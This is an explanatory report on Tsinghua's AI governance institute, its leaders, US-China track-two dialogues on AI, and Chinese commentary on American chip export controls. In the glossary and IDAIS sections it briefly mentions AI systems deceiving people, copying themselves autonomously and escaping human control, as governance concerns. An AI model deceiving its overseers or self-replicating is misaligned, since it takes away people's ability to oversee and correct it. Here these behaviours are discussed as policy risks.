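# Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and US-China relations on AI

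## The institute, its leaders and their ties to the Chinese state and the West

The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) at Tsinghua University in Beijing studies how countries might govern artificial intelligence together. It does not build or regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). Its dean, Xue Lan, is a scholar of science and technology policy who earned his doctorate in the United States and now advises the Chinese government. The institute plays a part in US-China relations because its leaders meet American scholars and former officials, have ties to the Chinese state, and comment publicly on US policy toward Chinese AI.

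Much of that comment concerns export controls, which are rules that ban the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. The relevant ones mainly cover advanced AI chips, which are used to train and run AI models, and the machines that make those chips. The meetings include official talks (track one), in which governments deal with each other directly, and track-two dialogue, in which scholars, former officials and other experts meet regularly without formally representing their governments. Track-two participants can suggest ideas without committing anyone to them, but they cannot deliver anything on a government's behalf.

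### What the institute does

Tsinghua approved the institute in April 2020. On its website, I-AIIG gives two aims beyond research itself: to raise Tsinghua's academic influence and policy leadership in the world, and "to provide intellectual support for China's active engagement in this arena". The second aim openly ties the institute to national policy, but it is unclear whether the support consists mostly of shaping Chinese policy or mostly of explaining it to foreigners.

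The institute's main event is the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. The first took place on 18 and 19 December 2020, with the United Nations Development Programme as its international partner. I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2020* reports an attendance of 70 guests and more than 200 people online. The forum met at the University of Melbourne in November 2025. The institute also holds lectures, publishes newsletters and runs a competition in which young people propose uses of AI for the UN's development goals.

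Much of its recent work involves the United Nations. On 6 July 2026, I-AIIG and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance hosted an official side event at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. I-AIIG also houses a United Nations University hub on ethical and responsible AI, announced in *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub* (2026). Its Western partners include Carnegie Mellon University, Cambridge and the Technical University of Munich.

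Little of I-AIIG's research is about chips or American policy. The three academic papers it featured on its home page in 2026 cover how citizens react to automated replies from government, what the public thinks of AI, and why some governments adopt AI faster than others.

The institute also does not do technical AI safety work. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest looked for Chinese organisations that could work with foreign AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that several countries have set up to study the risks of advanced AI and, in some cases, to test models. They listed I-AIIG among the five most promising candidates, but for international cooperation only. They did not credit it with technical research and evaluations, or with work on standards, but credited the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institution, with all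 of these.

### Xue Lan

Xue received a PhD in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University in 1991. He was then an assistant professor at George Washington University until he returned to China in 1996 to teach at Tsinghua, according to his Schwarzman College biography. From 2000 to 2018 he was associate dean, executive associate dean and then dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management. He is now dean of Schwarzman College, which runs an international master's programme at Tsinghua. About 80 percent of its students come from outside China, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank separate from Carnegie Mellon. Xue also holds two American posts, as an adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon and a non-resident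 senior fellow of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank.

Xue is a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and Singer and colleagues describe him as an important external adviser to it. He also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, which advises the Ministry of Science and Technology. In 2021 that committee published a set of ethical norms for AI, including that AI should always remain under human control. Both posts are formal state roles, which critics point to when they ask how independently he can speak, but they do not make him a diplomat or give him authority to negotiate for China.

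Some biographies of Xue are out of date. Georgetown University's, for instance, places him in two US-China research groups, one on business and trade and the other on managing strategic competition, but still calls him dean of the public policy school, a job he left in 2018. Pages with a recent date are better evidence of which posts he still holds. On 8 October 2026 a Shandong broadcaster published an essay under Xue's name, *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* ("Global AI governance: current state and opportunities"), with a byline that calls him dean of Schwarzman College (Xue, 2026). A Fudan University profile dated 16 July 2026 lists him as dean of both the college and I-AIIG and as head of the national AI committee.

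It is a little less certain that Xue still holds the State Council post and the two American ones. The latest page to list all three is a 2026 University of Hong Kong biography, but its wording is almost identical to Schwarzman College's English text, so the two pages don't independently confirm each other. Fudan's profile omits all three, but it is only a few lines long and leaves out much else. There is no sign that Xue has given up any of the posts, so they are probably current.

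Xue also sits on the UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration in a personal capacity. Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that he had a new term, lasting until July 2029.

### Xiao Qian, CISS and the question of who speaks for the institute

I-AIIG has two vice deans, Liang Zheng and Xiao Qian. Xiao, a former diplomat, matters more for relations with the United States. According to her I-AIIG profile, she worked in the Foreign Ministry from 2003 to 2014, with postings to the Chinese embassies in Russia and Britain. In 2015 she joined the staff of the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. That year she also began organising meetings between Chinese and American experts for an institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. She moved to Tsinghua in January 2019.

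Xiao is also deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which is easy to confuse with I-AIIG. CISS is older and covers security in general. By its own account, it was founded on 7 November 2018, studies the international order and offers policy suggestions to decision-makers. It also has its own head. Singer and colleagues write that Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads the centre, but Da Wei is the director on CISS's staff list. CISS, not I-AIIG, has held a track-two dialogue on AI with Brookings since October 2019.

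Xiao's bylines show how CISS and I-AIIG get mixed up. In August 2026 she published *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, an essay about the coming official talks, in the American magazine *Foreign Policy*. The English byline gives only her CISS post, but the byline on the Chinese translation on CISS's website gives both posts. Only a reader of the Chinese version could reasonably cite the essay as coming from I-AIIG. The safest description is that the views are Xiao's own and that she published them in English as deputy director of CISS. Xue's October 2026 essay calls for the same care, since its byline names his professorship and Schwarzman College but not I-AIIG.

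The chair of the institute's academic committee is Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Yao also leads Tsinghua's College of AI. Another member, Ya-Qin Zhang, was the founding dean of AIR, Tsinghua's institute for AI industry research. According to AIR, he was president of the Chinese internet company Baidu from 2014 to 2019, after 16 years as an executive at Microsoft. Yao has spoken bluntly about the dangers of AI. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, he described it as a new species far more powerful than people and said, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

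That is Yao's opinion, and his chairmanship of the Academic Committee does not make it I-AIIG's position. I-AIIG's *Academic Committee* page also lists Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who campaigns for governments to regulate AI. Neither his membership nor the links to his interviews on I-AIIG's home page make his views Tsinghua policy.

The institute publishes annual overviews, research reports and the outcome reports of its forum in its own name, and these are the sources for an I-AIIG position. An article by Xue or Xiao, or an interview with either, is good evidence of what the leadership thinks, especially where the byline includes the I-AIIG title, but it is one person's statement.

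### CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

Xue and Yao are also among the leading figures of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes elsewhere. It grew partly out of China's absence from the international network of such institutes, which had ten founding members when the United States convened its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Some Chinese experts joined parts of that meeting. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) suggests that China was not a member at least partly because it had no such institute.

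I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted CnAISDA's launch in February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris AI Action Summit, according to Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people for their study. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, described CnAISDA's website on 6 February and gave 11 February as the date of the launch event. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, gives February 2025 in its web version but June 2025 in its PDF. The June date is wrong, and may come from the publication of Singer and colleagues' study that month.

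CnAISDA is a coalition of organisations that already existed. DigiChina counted eight at the start:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked think tank
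- the China Center for Information Industry Development, which sits under the industry ministry

Its Chinese name uses "network" instead of "association" and puts "development" before "safety". Singer and colleagues think the change of order may be deliberate, to emphasize safety to foreigners and development at home. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, which makes it hard to translate.

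CnAISDA had not announced a director when DigiChina wrote about it, only a list of ten "experts". Fu Ying became its public face, although Singer and colleagues found no mention of her on its website. Its address and telephone number are Tsinghua's. The people who run I-AIIG are thus close to the centre of CnAISDA, but seven other organisations also belong to it, so its documents are not I-AIIG documents.

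CnAISDA can represent China in discussions with other countries' institutes, bring experts together and advise the government. At its launch in Paris, it circulated a proposal that included early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it hosted panels with foreign experts, and Chinese AI companies renewed voluntary safety commitments under its name. DeepSeek, one of the best known of the 17 companies that signed the original commitments in December 2024, was not among those that renewed them.

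CnAISDA cannot compel companies to act, and it does not test models itself, though some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers in October 2025 and written by the same people as the Carnegie study, found that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Britain set up its institute with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The comparison is slightly unfair, since Canada and France, like China, chose to link existing bodies, but it gives an idea of how little CnAISDA could do alone.

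Fu wrote that it had government support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed this. Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government is responsible for it or what the support consists of.

American export controls already apply to part of this network. In March 2025 the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with the listed body or transferring technology to it. Non-commercial contact remains legal, but it is not entirely clear when a conversation about AI safety becomes a transfer of technology. The AI Frontiers article predicts that the listing will put some Americans off talking to BAAI at all.

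## Exchanges with American and other Western institutions since 2019

The longest-running of these exchanges, a dialogue with Brookings on AI in national security that began in October 2019, is a CISS project, not an I-AIIG one. I-AIIG's main link to it is Xiao Qian, who works for both Tsinghua centres and is named first on the Chinese team list in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Report* (2024) on the dialogue. Xue has a Brookings fellowship but is not named on the list. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified", so his absence from it does not quite prove that he took no part.

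### The Brookings-CISS dialogue

The two teams wanted to learn how each country decides when to use AI in its national security systems, and whether they could agree on limits. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both private, paid for the meetings. The teams met in neutral countries, or online during the pandemic. In 2024 the Chinese team included academics, think-tank researchers and two retired senior colonels who had worked at China's National Defense University. The Americans include Ryan Hass, who runs Brookings' China centre; R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official.

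After nine rounds, the teams had agreed on a few principles, which Hass and Kahl set out in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, which requires armies to tell fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm disproportionate to the military gain. Humans should keep appropriate oversight or control of such weapons, and humans, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

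Most of this commits nobody to much, since "appropriate" can mean nearly anything. The nuclear principle is more definite, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a version of it in November 2024. The experts had agreed on it first, so they may have helped, but the two governments could also have reached it independently.

The teams also found that they used the same words differently, which Brookings (2025) described at a public event in January 2025 as an early obstacle to understanding the other side's views precisely. They responded with a glossary of AI terms, first released in August 2024. Each side publishes its own list, and neither list is official. CISS had reported "joint interpretation" of 25 terms, but Hass and Kahl wrote that the teams had deliberately compared their governments' definitions instead of looking for a common one.

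The entries on autonomous weapons show why the differences matter. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American experts use the Pentagon's definition: a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This covers weapons that an operator is watching and could override. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts follow a working paper that China gave the UN in 2022, which proposes to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least these five traits together:

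- it carries enough force to kill
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in its mission
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets
- it learns and expands its functions in ways that people cannot predict

Under the American definition, a drone that picks and attacks its own targets is an autonomous weapon even if its operator can call it back. China's proposed ban would not cover such a drone, and few armies would want the weapons it does cover. An American who heard a Chinese colleague support a ban on autonomous weapons could therefore badly misjudge what the ban would prohibit.

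Both sides might readily put the phrase "meaningful human control" in a joint statement. The American experts, drawing on a primer by two scholars, say it requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, along with proper testing and training. The Chinese experts say it means that humans confirm the critical steps, such as verifying the target and approving the strike. But they also warn that it is not an official military term, and the Pentagon's directive instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". So the two governments could endorse "meaningful human control" even though neither military has a rule that the phrase refers to.

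The American experts define "loss of control", a newer term in the glossary, as people no longer being able to direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by the law professor Li Qiang, has a similar core definition but, unlike the American one, also includes extremists or terrorists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Most Americans in the field would call that misuse, because the AI is doing what its user wants. If the two countries ever agreed to tell each other about loss-of-control incidents, they would differ on which incidents the agreement covered.

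Much of the glossary repeats official documents that a diligent reader could have found, but the entry on loss of control is more useful. Li Qiang notes that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term for AI, so the dialogue gave Chinese experts a reason to write one.

The later rounds moved from weapons towards the risks of advanced AI in general. At the 12th, in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). In Dubai that November, they worked on a scheme for sorting AI risks into tiers. They also ran scenario exercises, one on threats from non-state actors and one on AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025). More than 40 people attended the 14th round in Munich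 in February 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026) lists its subjects as loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, and the effects of AI on nuclear and biological security. CISS has held a similar dialogue with European experts since 2024.

In June 2026 CISS published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a report of five essays on AI safety, US-China cooperation, the two countries' paths to artificial general intelligence, military AI and disinformation. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) say that they drew on insights from the 14 rounds of the dialogue, but members of the CISS project wrote all five essays and no American signed any of them.

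Sun Chenghao's essay has the most specific proposals. Sun wants China and the United States to persuade Britain, France and Russia to accept human control over nuclear weapons, and then to extend the principle to other strategic weapons. Track-two experts would work out which ones. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He suggests examining each step of deployment and decision-making to find where AI would be most dangerous. Experts without secret information could at least begin that work.

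### Georgetown and the institute's own forum

Xue's documented meetings with American scholars on US-China rivalry began in April 2018 at Georgetown University in Washington. He had convened a research group on business and trade with Abraham Newman of Georgetown and Henry Farrell of George Washington University, which first met that month. The group discussed AI among many other topics. In Georgetown University's *Research Dialogue on Business and Trade, Spring 2018* (2018), Xue argued that innovation disputes "can only be resolved by negotiations based on mutual respect and understanding", along with accurate analysis. Three members soon published a commentary in the *Washington Post* on Donald Trump and Chinese economic nationalism. The group met three times, the last in 2019, according to Georgetown University's *Business and Trade*.

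Georgetown also lists Xue as a member of its group on managing strategic competition, which Dennis Wilder and Evan Medeiros of Georgetown convened with Wang Jisi of Peking University. The group held three workshops between 2017 and 2019, and Xue sat on the economy and technology panel at the one in April 2019. The programme for that workshop, in Georgetown University's *Research Workshop on Managing Competition and the Future of U.S.-China Relations* (2019), ends with a dinner discussion with State Department officials but does not record who stayed for it. Several members later wrote chapters for *Cold Rivals* (2023), which Medeiros edited. Both groups had finished before I-AIIG existed, so they are evidence of Xue's contacts rather than the institute's.

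The institute's yearly International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum is a large public conference, unlike a closed dialogue. The 2025 forum in Melbourne was about how global collaboration could make AI safer and more inclusive, and it produced an outcome report. I-AIIG's home page describes the participants only by type, as scholars, policymakers, executives and people from international organisations. An Australian university hosted the forum, which shows that I-AIIG can still find Western partners for a public event. But a conference like this mostly helps people share ideas and make contacts, and is not designed to settle issues between the US and Chinese governments.

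### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Members of I-AIIG's academic committee helped start a more ambitious series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), at which leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere discuss extreme risks from AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* credits four people with initiating the first meeting in October 2023: Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also has a Turing Award. The first three sit on I-AIIG's committee. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, convenes the series, and I-AIIG does not run it.

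*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists 19 people behind the first statement, from Ditchley Park near Oxford. They include Yao and Zhang but not Xue. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines for AI. Two of these were that AI systems should not copy themselves autonomously and should not help to develop weapons. By then, the leading scientists involved in the series included Yao, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner.

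Xue's best-documented link to one of the statements is from the Venice meeting in September 2024, where participants discussed how to enforce the red lines. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists him among the governance experts who developed the proposals with Yao, Bengio and Hinton. This does not establish that he signed the statement, so "participant" is a safer description than "signatory". IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) treats AI safety as something that benefits every country. Its three main recommendations are that governments prepare for emergencies, establish a framework for assuring safety that includes independent audits, and support independent research on how to verify safety claims.

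The Venice sessions covered early warning thresholds, according to Tsinghua University. Five months later, CnAISDA, in which Xue and Yao are leading figures, included such thresholds in the proposal it circulated in Paris. CnAISDA may not have got the idea from Venice, since it was already common among AI safety researchers. Still, this is a rare case in which a subject discussed at one of these meetings also appears in a document from a body that has Chinese government support.

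The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with the risk that AI systems will deceive people. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists Xue and Fu Ying among those who attended. Tsinghua experts signed the 2026 London declaration on losing control of increasingly autonomous AI, but Xue may not have been one of them.

Xue also went to a separate conference on AI safety research in Singapore in April 2025. Euronews (2025) quoted him calling its synthesis of research "a promising sign that the global community is coming together".

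### The *Science* paper of May 2024

Xue co-authored "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in the American journal *Science* on 20 May 2024. His co-authors included Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Zhang and the Nobel-winning psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Tsinghua University's announcement of the article, *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024), includes a Chinese translation and lists the I-AIIG roles of all three Tsinghua authors.

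The authors think AI better than humans at many critical tasks could arrive this decade or the next, and that people could irreversibly lose control of it. They estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, so they ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

The paper's main proposal for regulation is to write rules in advance that take effect when AI reaches given levels of capability. Strict requirements apply automatically if progress is fast and relax if it is slow, so people who disagree about the speed of AI progress can support the same law. The paper also calls for outside auditors to have full access to frontier models from the start of development, because tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out.

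They put the burden of proof on developers for the same reason. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. Aircraft and medical device makers already do this. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, have experts check the argument and hold the developer liable if its claims proved false.

The English text says that regulators should require whistleblower protections, incident reporting, registration of frontier systems and monitoring of supercomputer use. The Chinese translation omits the first two. It is loose elsewhere too, so the omission may be careless, but it gave Chinese readers a version that puts more weight on state supervision and offers less protection to employees who speak out.

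### Doubts about the meetings and shrinking contact

Edelman and Xiao appeared together at a UN conference on AI and security in Geneva in the summer of 2026. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded there, Hass said he had often heard scepticism about track-two dialogue, both in government and since leaving it. Edelman responded that officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies, so outsiders can explore ideas for them, while governments keep "total deniability" and can ignore the results. But he did not think track two could ever claim better access than official talks. Hass added that progress is "very jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing before things suddenly improve.

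Both men have spent seven years on this dialogue and have an obvious interest in defending it. Hass also gave some evidence against it. He called the official AI talks of 2024 "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations, even though experts had been holding quiet discussions for more than four years.

Yaqi Li, who supports the exchanges, explains part of the problem in a prize essay, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026). Li argues that in Washington, the people who attend track-two meetings and the people who brief Congress on competition with China belong to largely separate professional worlds. For example, no mechanism carries the glossary's definitions into the work of the American standards agency. This argument does not depend on Li's view of the glossary, which is perhaps too favorable. Li praises its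 definitions of "frontier model" and "autonomous capability", although neither is an entry in the American list.

The Chinese side has nearly the opposite difficulty. Chinese institutions are close enough to the state to be heard, so Western partners wonder whether a Chinese co-author is offering independent analysis or a government message. They have reasons to wonder about CISS, which says it accepts research commissions from the foreign, science and finance ministries. Some members of its team also remain anonymous. Yet an expert with no ties to the Chinese government would be a poor guide to its thinking, and the American team also includes former officials.

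Li gives no example of Beijing making a joint text serve its purposes. Critics would have a stronger case against the texts that CISS publishes alone. The introduction to the June 2026 report mentions 14 rounds of talks with Brookings, and Xiao's essay then says that Washington needs "a shift in mindset" while describing China as repeatedly open to dialogue. A hurried reader could easily mistake this for a conclusion of the dialogue. This gives Beijing a small benefit, but the American team can publish its own views in the same way.

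These doubts are familiar in China too. Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) lists "Is Track II dialogue merely talking?" as a segment of a podcast Xiao hosted in May 2026. Her guests came from two Chinese universities and Alibaba's research arm, and they had experience of Track II dialogues, so the panel was not hostile to them.

In her *Foreign Policy* essay of August 2026, Xiao complained that opportunities for Chinese and American researchers to engage directly "have become increasingly limited". She wrote that researchers who join a technical discussion in good faith should not have to fear political, regulatory or reputational trouble for themselves or their employers, or later difficulty travelling. She asked for safe venues, online or in third countries.

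Xiao gave no figures and did not say which government was more to blame. She says that ordinary contact between researchers is disappearing, such as an engineer in Beijing comparing test methods with a colleague in California. This is compatible with the growth of the Brookings-CISS dialogue, whose last two rounds drew more than 30 and then more than 40 people, and with Li's view that research cooperation on AI governance has intensified. The dialogue consists of organised meetings, largely of policy experts, with private money and a neutral venue, which an engineer contacting a colleague does not have.

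## Responses to American chip controls and technology competition, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, chipmaking machines and related technical support. Earlier restrictions had singled out firms such as Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls the 2022 rules a decisive shift because they directly targeted compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models.

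Washington tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, and has since both tightened and loosened them. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In August 2025 Donald Trump authorised licensed sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip from the American company Nvidia. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Until then, its default had been to refuse them.

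Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting time on American chips in foreign data centres. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will use their advanced chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls said it wanted the rules on remote access to match those on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

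Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". One H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, scores nearly 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s, a tiny number by the standards of frontier AI. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

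### Xue on China's weaknesses and DeepSeek

Xue discussed the chip shortage in March 2024 on a panel in Beijing hosted by The Intellectual, a Chinese non-profit. The newsletter ChinaTalk published a translation that May. In *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, the newsletter's pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise (2024) noted that the panellists worried more about talent than about compute, which many people considered the main constraint on Chinese AI. Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, called the compute bottleneck "a relatively short-term problem". Xue said that China most lacked an "ecosystem" in which companies, universities and research institutes work together.

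An audience member asked whether the state could pool the country's best chips for a breakthrough. Xue replied that this might have worked decades ago under the planned economy, but "today it would be very difficult". The government was already building a national network to share compute, somewhat like a power grid, so Xue was doubting an idea close to official policy.

Xue was blunter in a speech on 1 April 2024, translated by Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. He said China had more than 130 large language models, but developers had made many of them by "encapsulation" (*taoke*, or putting a shell on something). A developer takes a foreign model that anyone can download, builds a product around it and presents the result as a new model. Some developers then combined several of these into a larger one. Xue thought such models had little originality, which makes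 the figure of 130 a poor measure of what China could do by itself.

He also said that the American ban on Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips was "choking" China's compute, and that the gap with the United States in language models had widened. But he blamed domestic problems too, including poor data, short-sighted investors and an innovation system in which work moves in a line from research to engineering to products.

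At the China Development Forum that spring, Xue questioned the American slogan "small yard, high fence", which refers to strict protection of a narrow set of technologies, and asked what a "small yard" means in technology. Some Americans ask this too. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Paul Triolo argues that the controls have gradually spread to large parts of the semiconductor and advanced computing industries. Triolo works for a firm that advises companies on China, but the November 2026 rule, which covers American chips in data centres in third countries, gives the question more force.

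In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a low reported cost. According to *DeepSeek shows how innovation can outpace raw computing power, says expert*, published the next month by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Xue said that chip restrictions had driven Chinese companies to innovate, "revealing the counterproductive nature of such tech embargoes". The quoted words are CGTN's paraphrase, so Xue may have put it more mildly. The claim is compatible with his 2024 complaint, since a shortage can hurt companies and make them more inventive.

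### Xiao on security and Xue on institutions, 2026

Xiao (2026) discussed technology competition more broadly in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, an essay that the *South China Morning Post* published on 22 April 2026 and CISS reposted on 2 May. She signed it as deputy director of CISS, so it is not an I-AIIG statement. The essay starts with a dispute over distillation, a technique in which a developer trains a smaller model to approximate a larger one. American companies and politicians had accused Chinese developers of using it to copy American models. Xiao replied that distillation's legal status is unclear and that American companies have used similar methods on each other.

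More broadly, she complains that Washington now treats engineering and intellectual property questions as matters of national security. "Excessive securitisation", she writes, could split the world's technology into rival blocs, raise costs and slow innovation. Developing countries would have to choose between building their own AI, which is expensive, and joining a foreign system whose rules they did not write. She concedes that the controls are closing off some of China's usual ways of getting technology, but thinks they are also speeding up work within China.

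The essay's best point is about developing countries, because it holds regardless of who is right about distillation. The rest depends more on what actually happened. Xiao describes Washington's beliefs as influential "whether fully substantiated or not", but if Chinese companies did copy American models without permission, the American response is less of an overreaction. Distillation also weakens the idea that clever methods can replace compute, because someone has to train the larger model first.

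Xue's speech at a Tsinghua conference, which the university published on 30 July 2026, was about how societies put AI to use and did not mention export controls. In *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, Xue (2026) compared today's language models to the engines of early cars. Cars changed society only after Ford made them cheap, governments built roads, and petrol stations, insurance, driving licences and traffic laws appeared. He said AI similarly needs rules on data and liability, companies willing to redesign their work, and public trust. He considered institutions, organisations and culture as important as technology, and thought China's generally positive attitude to AI would help.

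He credited "some scholars" with the idea that the next stage of competition may be between whole industrial and social systems. He then built on it, calling such a system a basis for China's move from follower to "shaper" of technology. Elsewhere he rejects talk of an "AI race", so he seems to object to a race between models more than to competition in general.

Xue's argument that chips are only part of what matters is convenient for a country short of them, but he did not invent it for that purpose, since he had already said in March 2024 that China's main weakness was its ecosystem. The argument still leaves the controls important, because compute is one of the four things he says a successful country needs, along with data governance, adaptable organisations and social trust. He said that lacking any one of them would make it hard to stay competitive.

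Liang Zheng, I-AIIG's other vice dean, does not appear to have made any prominent statement in English about the controls.

### Did DeepSeek show that the controls had failed?

The argument based on DeepSeek conflates two claims, that the controls spurred Chinese companies to innovate and that the controls failed. Decent evidence supports the first. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* cites better software and models that need less compute. Tom's Hardware reports in *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips* that Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, thanked the United States for the pressure that led to LogicFolding, Huawei's technique of stacking circuits in layers.

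Xu has an obvious reason to tell Washington that its policy backfired. According to the research group Epoch AI, LogicFolding will not reach Huawei's AI chips until 2030. China also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, cites a state chip fund from 2014 and an industrial plan from 2015. The controls probably sped up an existing effort.

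That does not mean the controls failed, because DeepSeek still relied on American chips. FDD attributes DeepSeek's main models to Nvidia chips from before the controls or to chips rented abroad. DeepSeek reported using H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits. Washington banned sales of the H800 to China in 2023.

Efficient methods also help whoever has more chips. If one country has three times as much compute as another, and both adopt a method that doubles what each chip can do, the ratio stays at three to one and the absolute gap doubles. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too.

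However, efficiency reduces the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability. DeepSeek is not much of a problem for the controls if the United States mainly wants to stay ahead, but every gain in efficiency makes it harder to stop China from ever building an AI system with some particular dangerous ability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that chip controls also cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

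### How much compute China has

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI) at the end of 2025 and China would have 4.6 million. The difference in compute would be larger because the American chips are more powerful on average.

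These projections err in both directions. They leave out chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies use through foreign clouds, but they also assume that Huawei would make 1.9 million of its two main AI chips in 2024 and 2025. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI study, puts total sales of those two chips at only about 1.5 million by March 2026.

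Harithas thought that each country's total number of chips mattered less than whether China could gather enough for one laboratory to keep up. According to the paper, China could already match the largest American training clusters, which had about 100,000 chips, and might keep pace as they grew to 300,000 or 500,000. But Harithas expected China to struggle by 2030, when training a single frontier model might take millions of chips.

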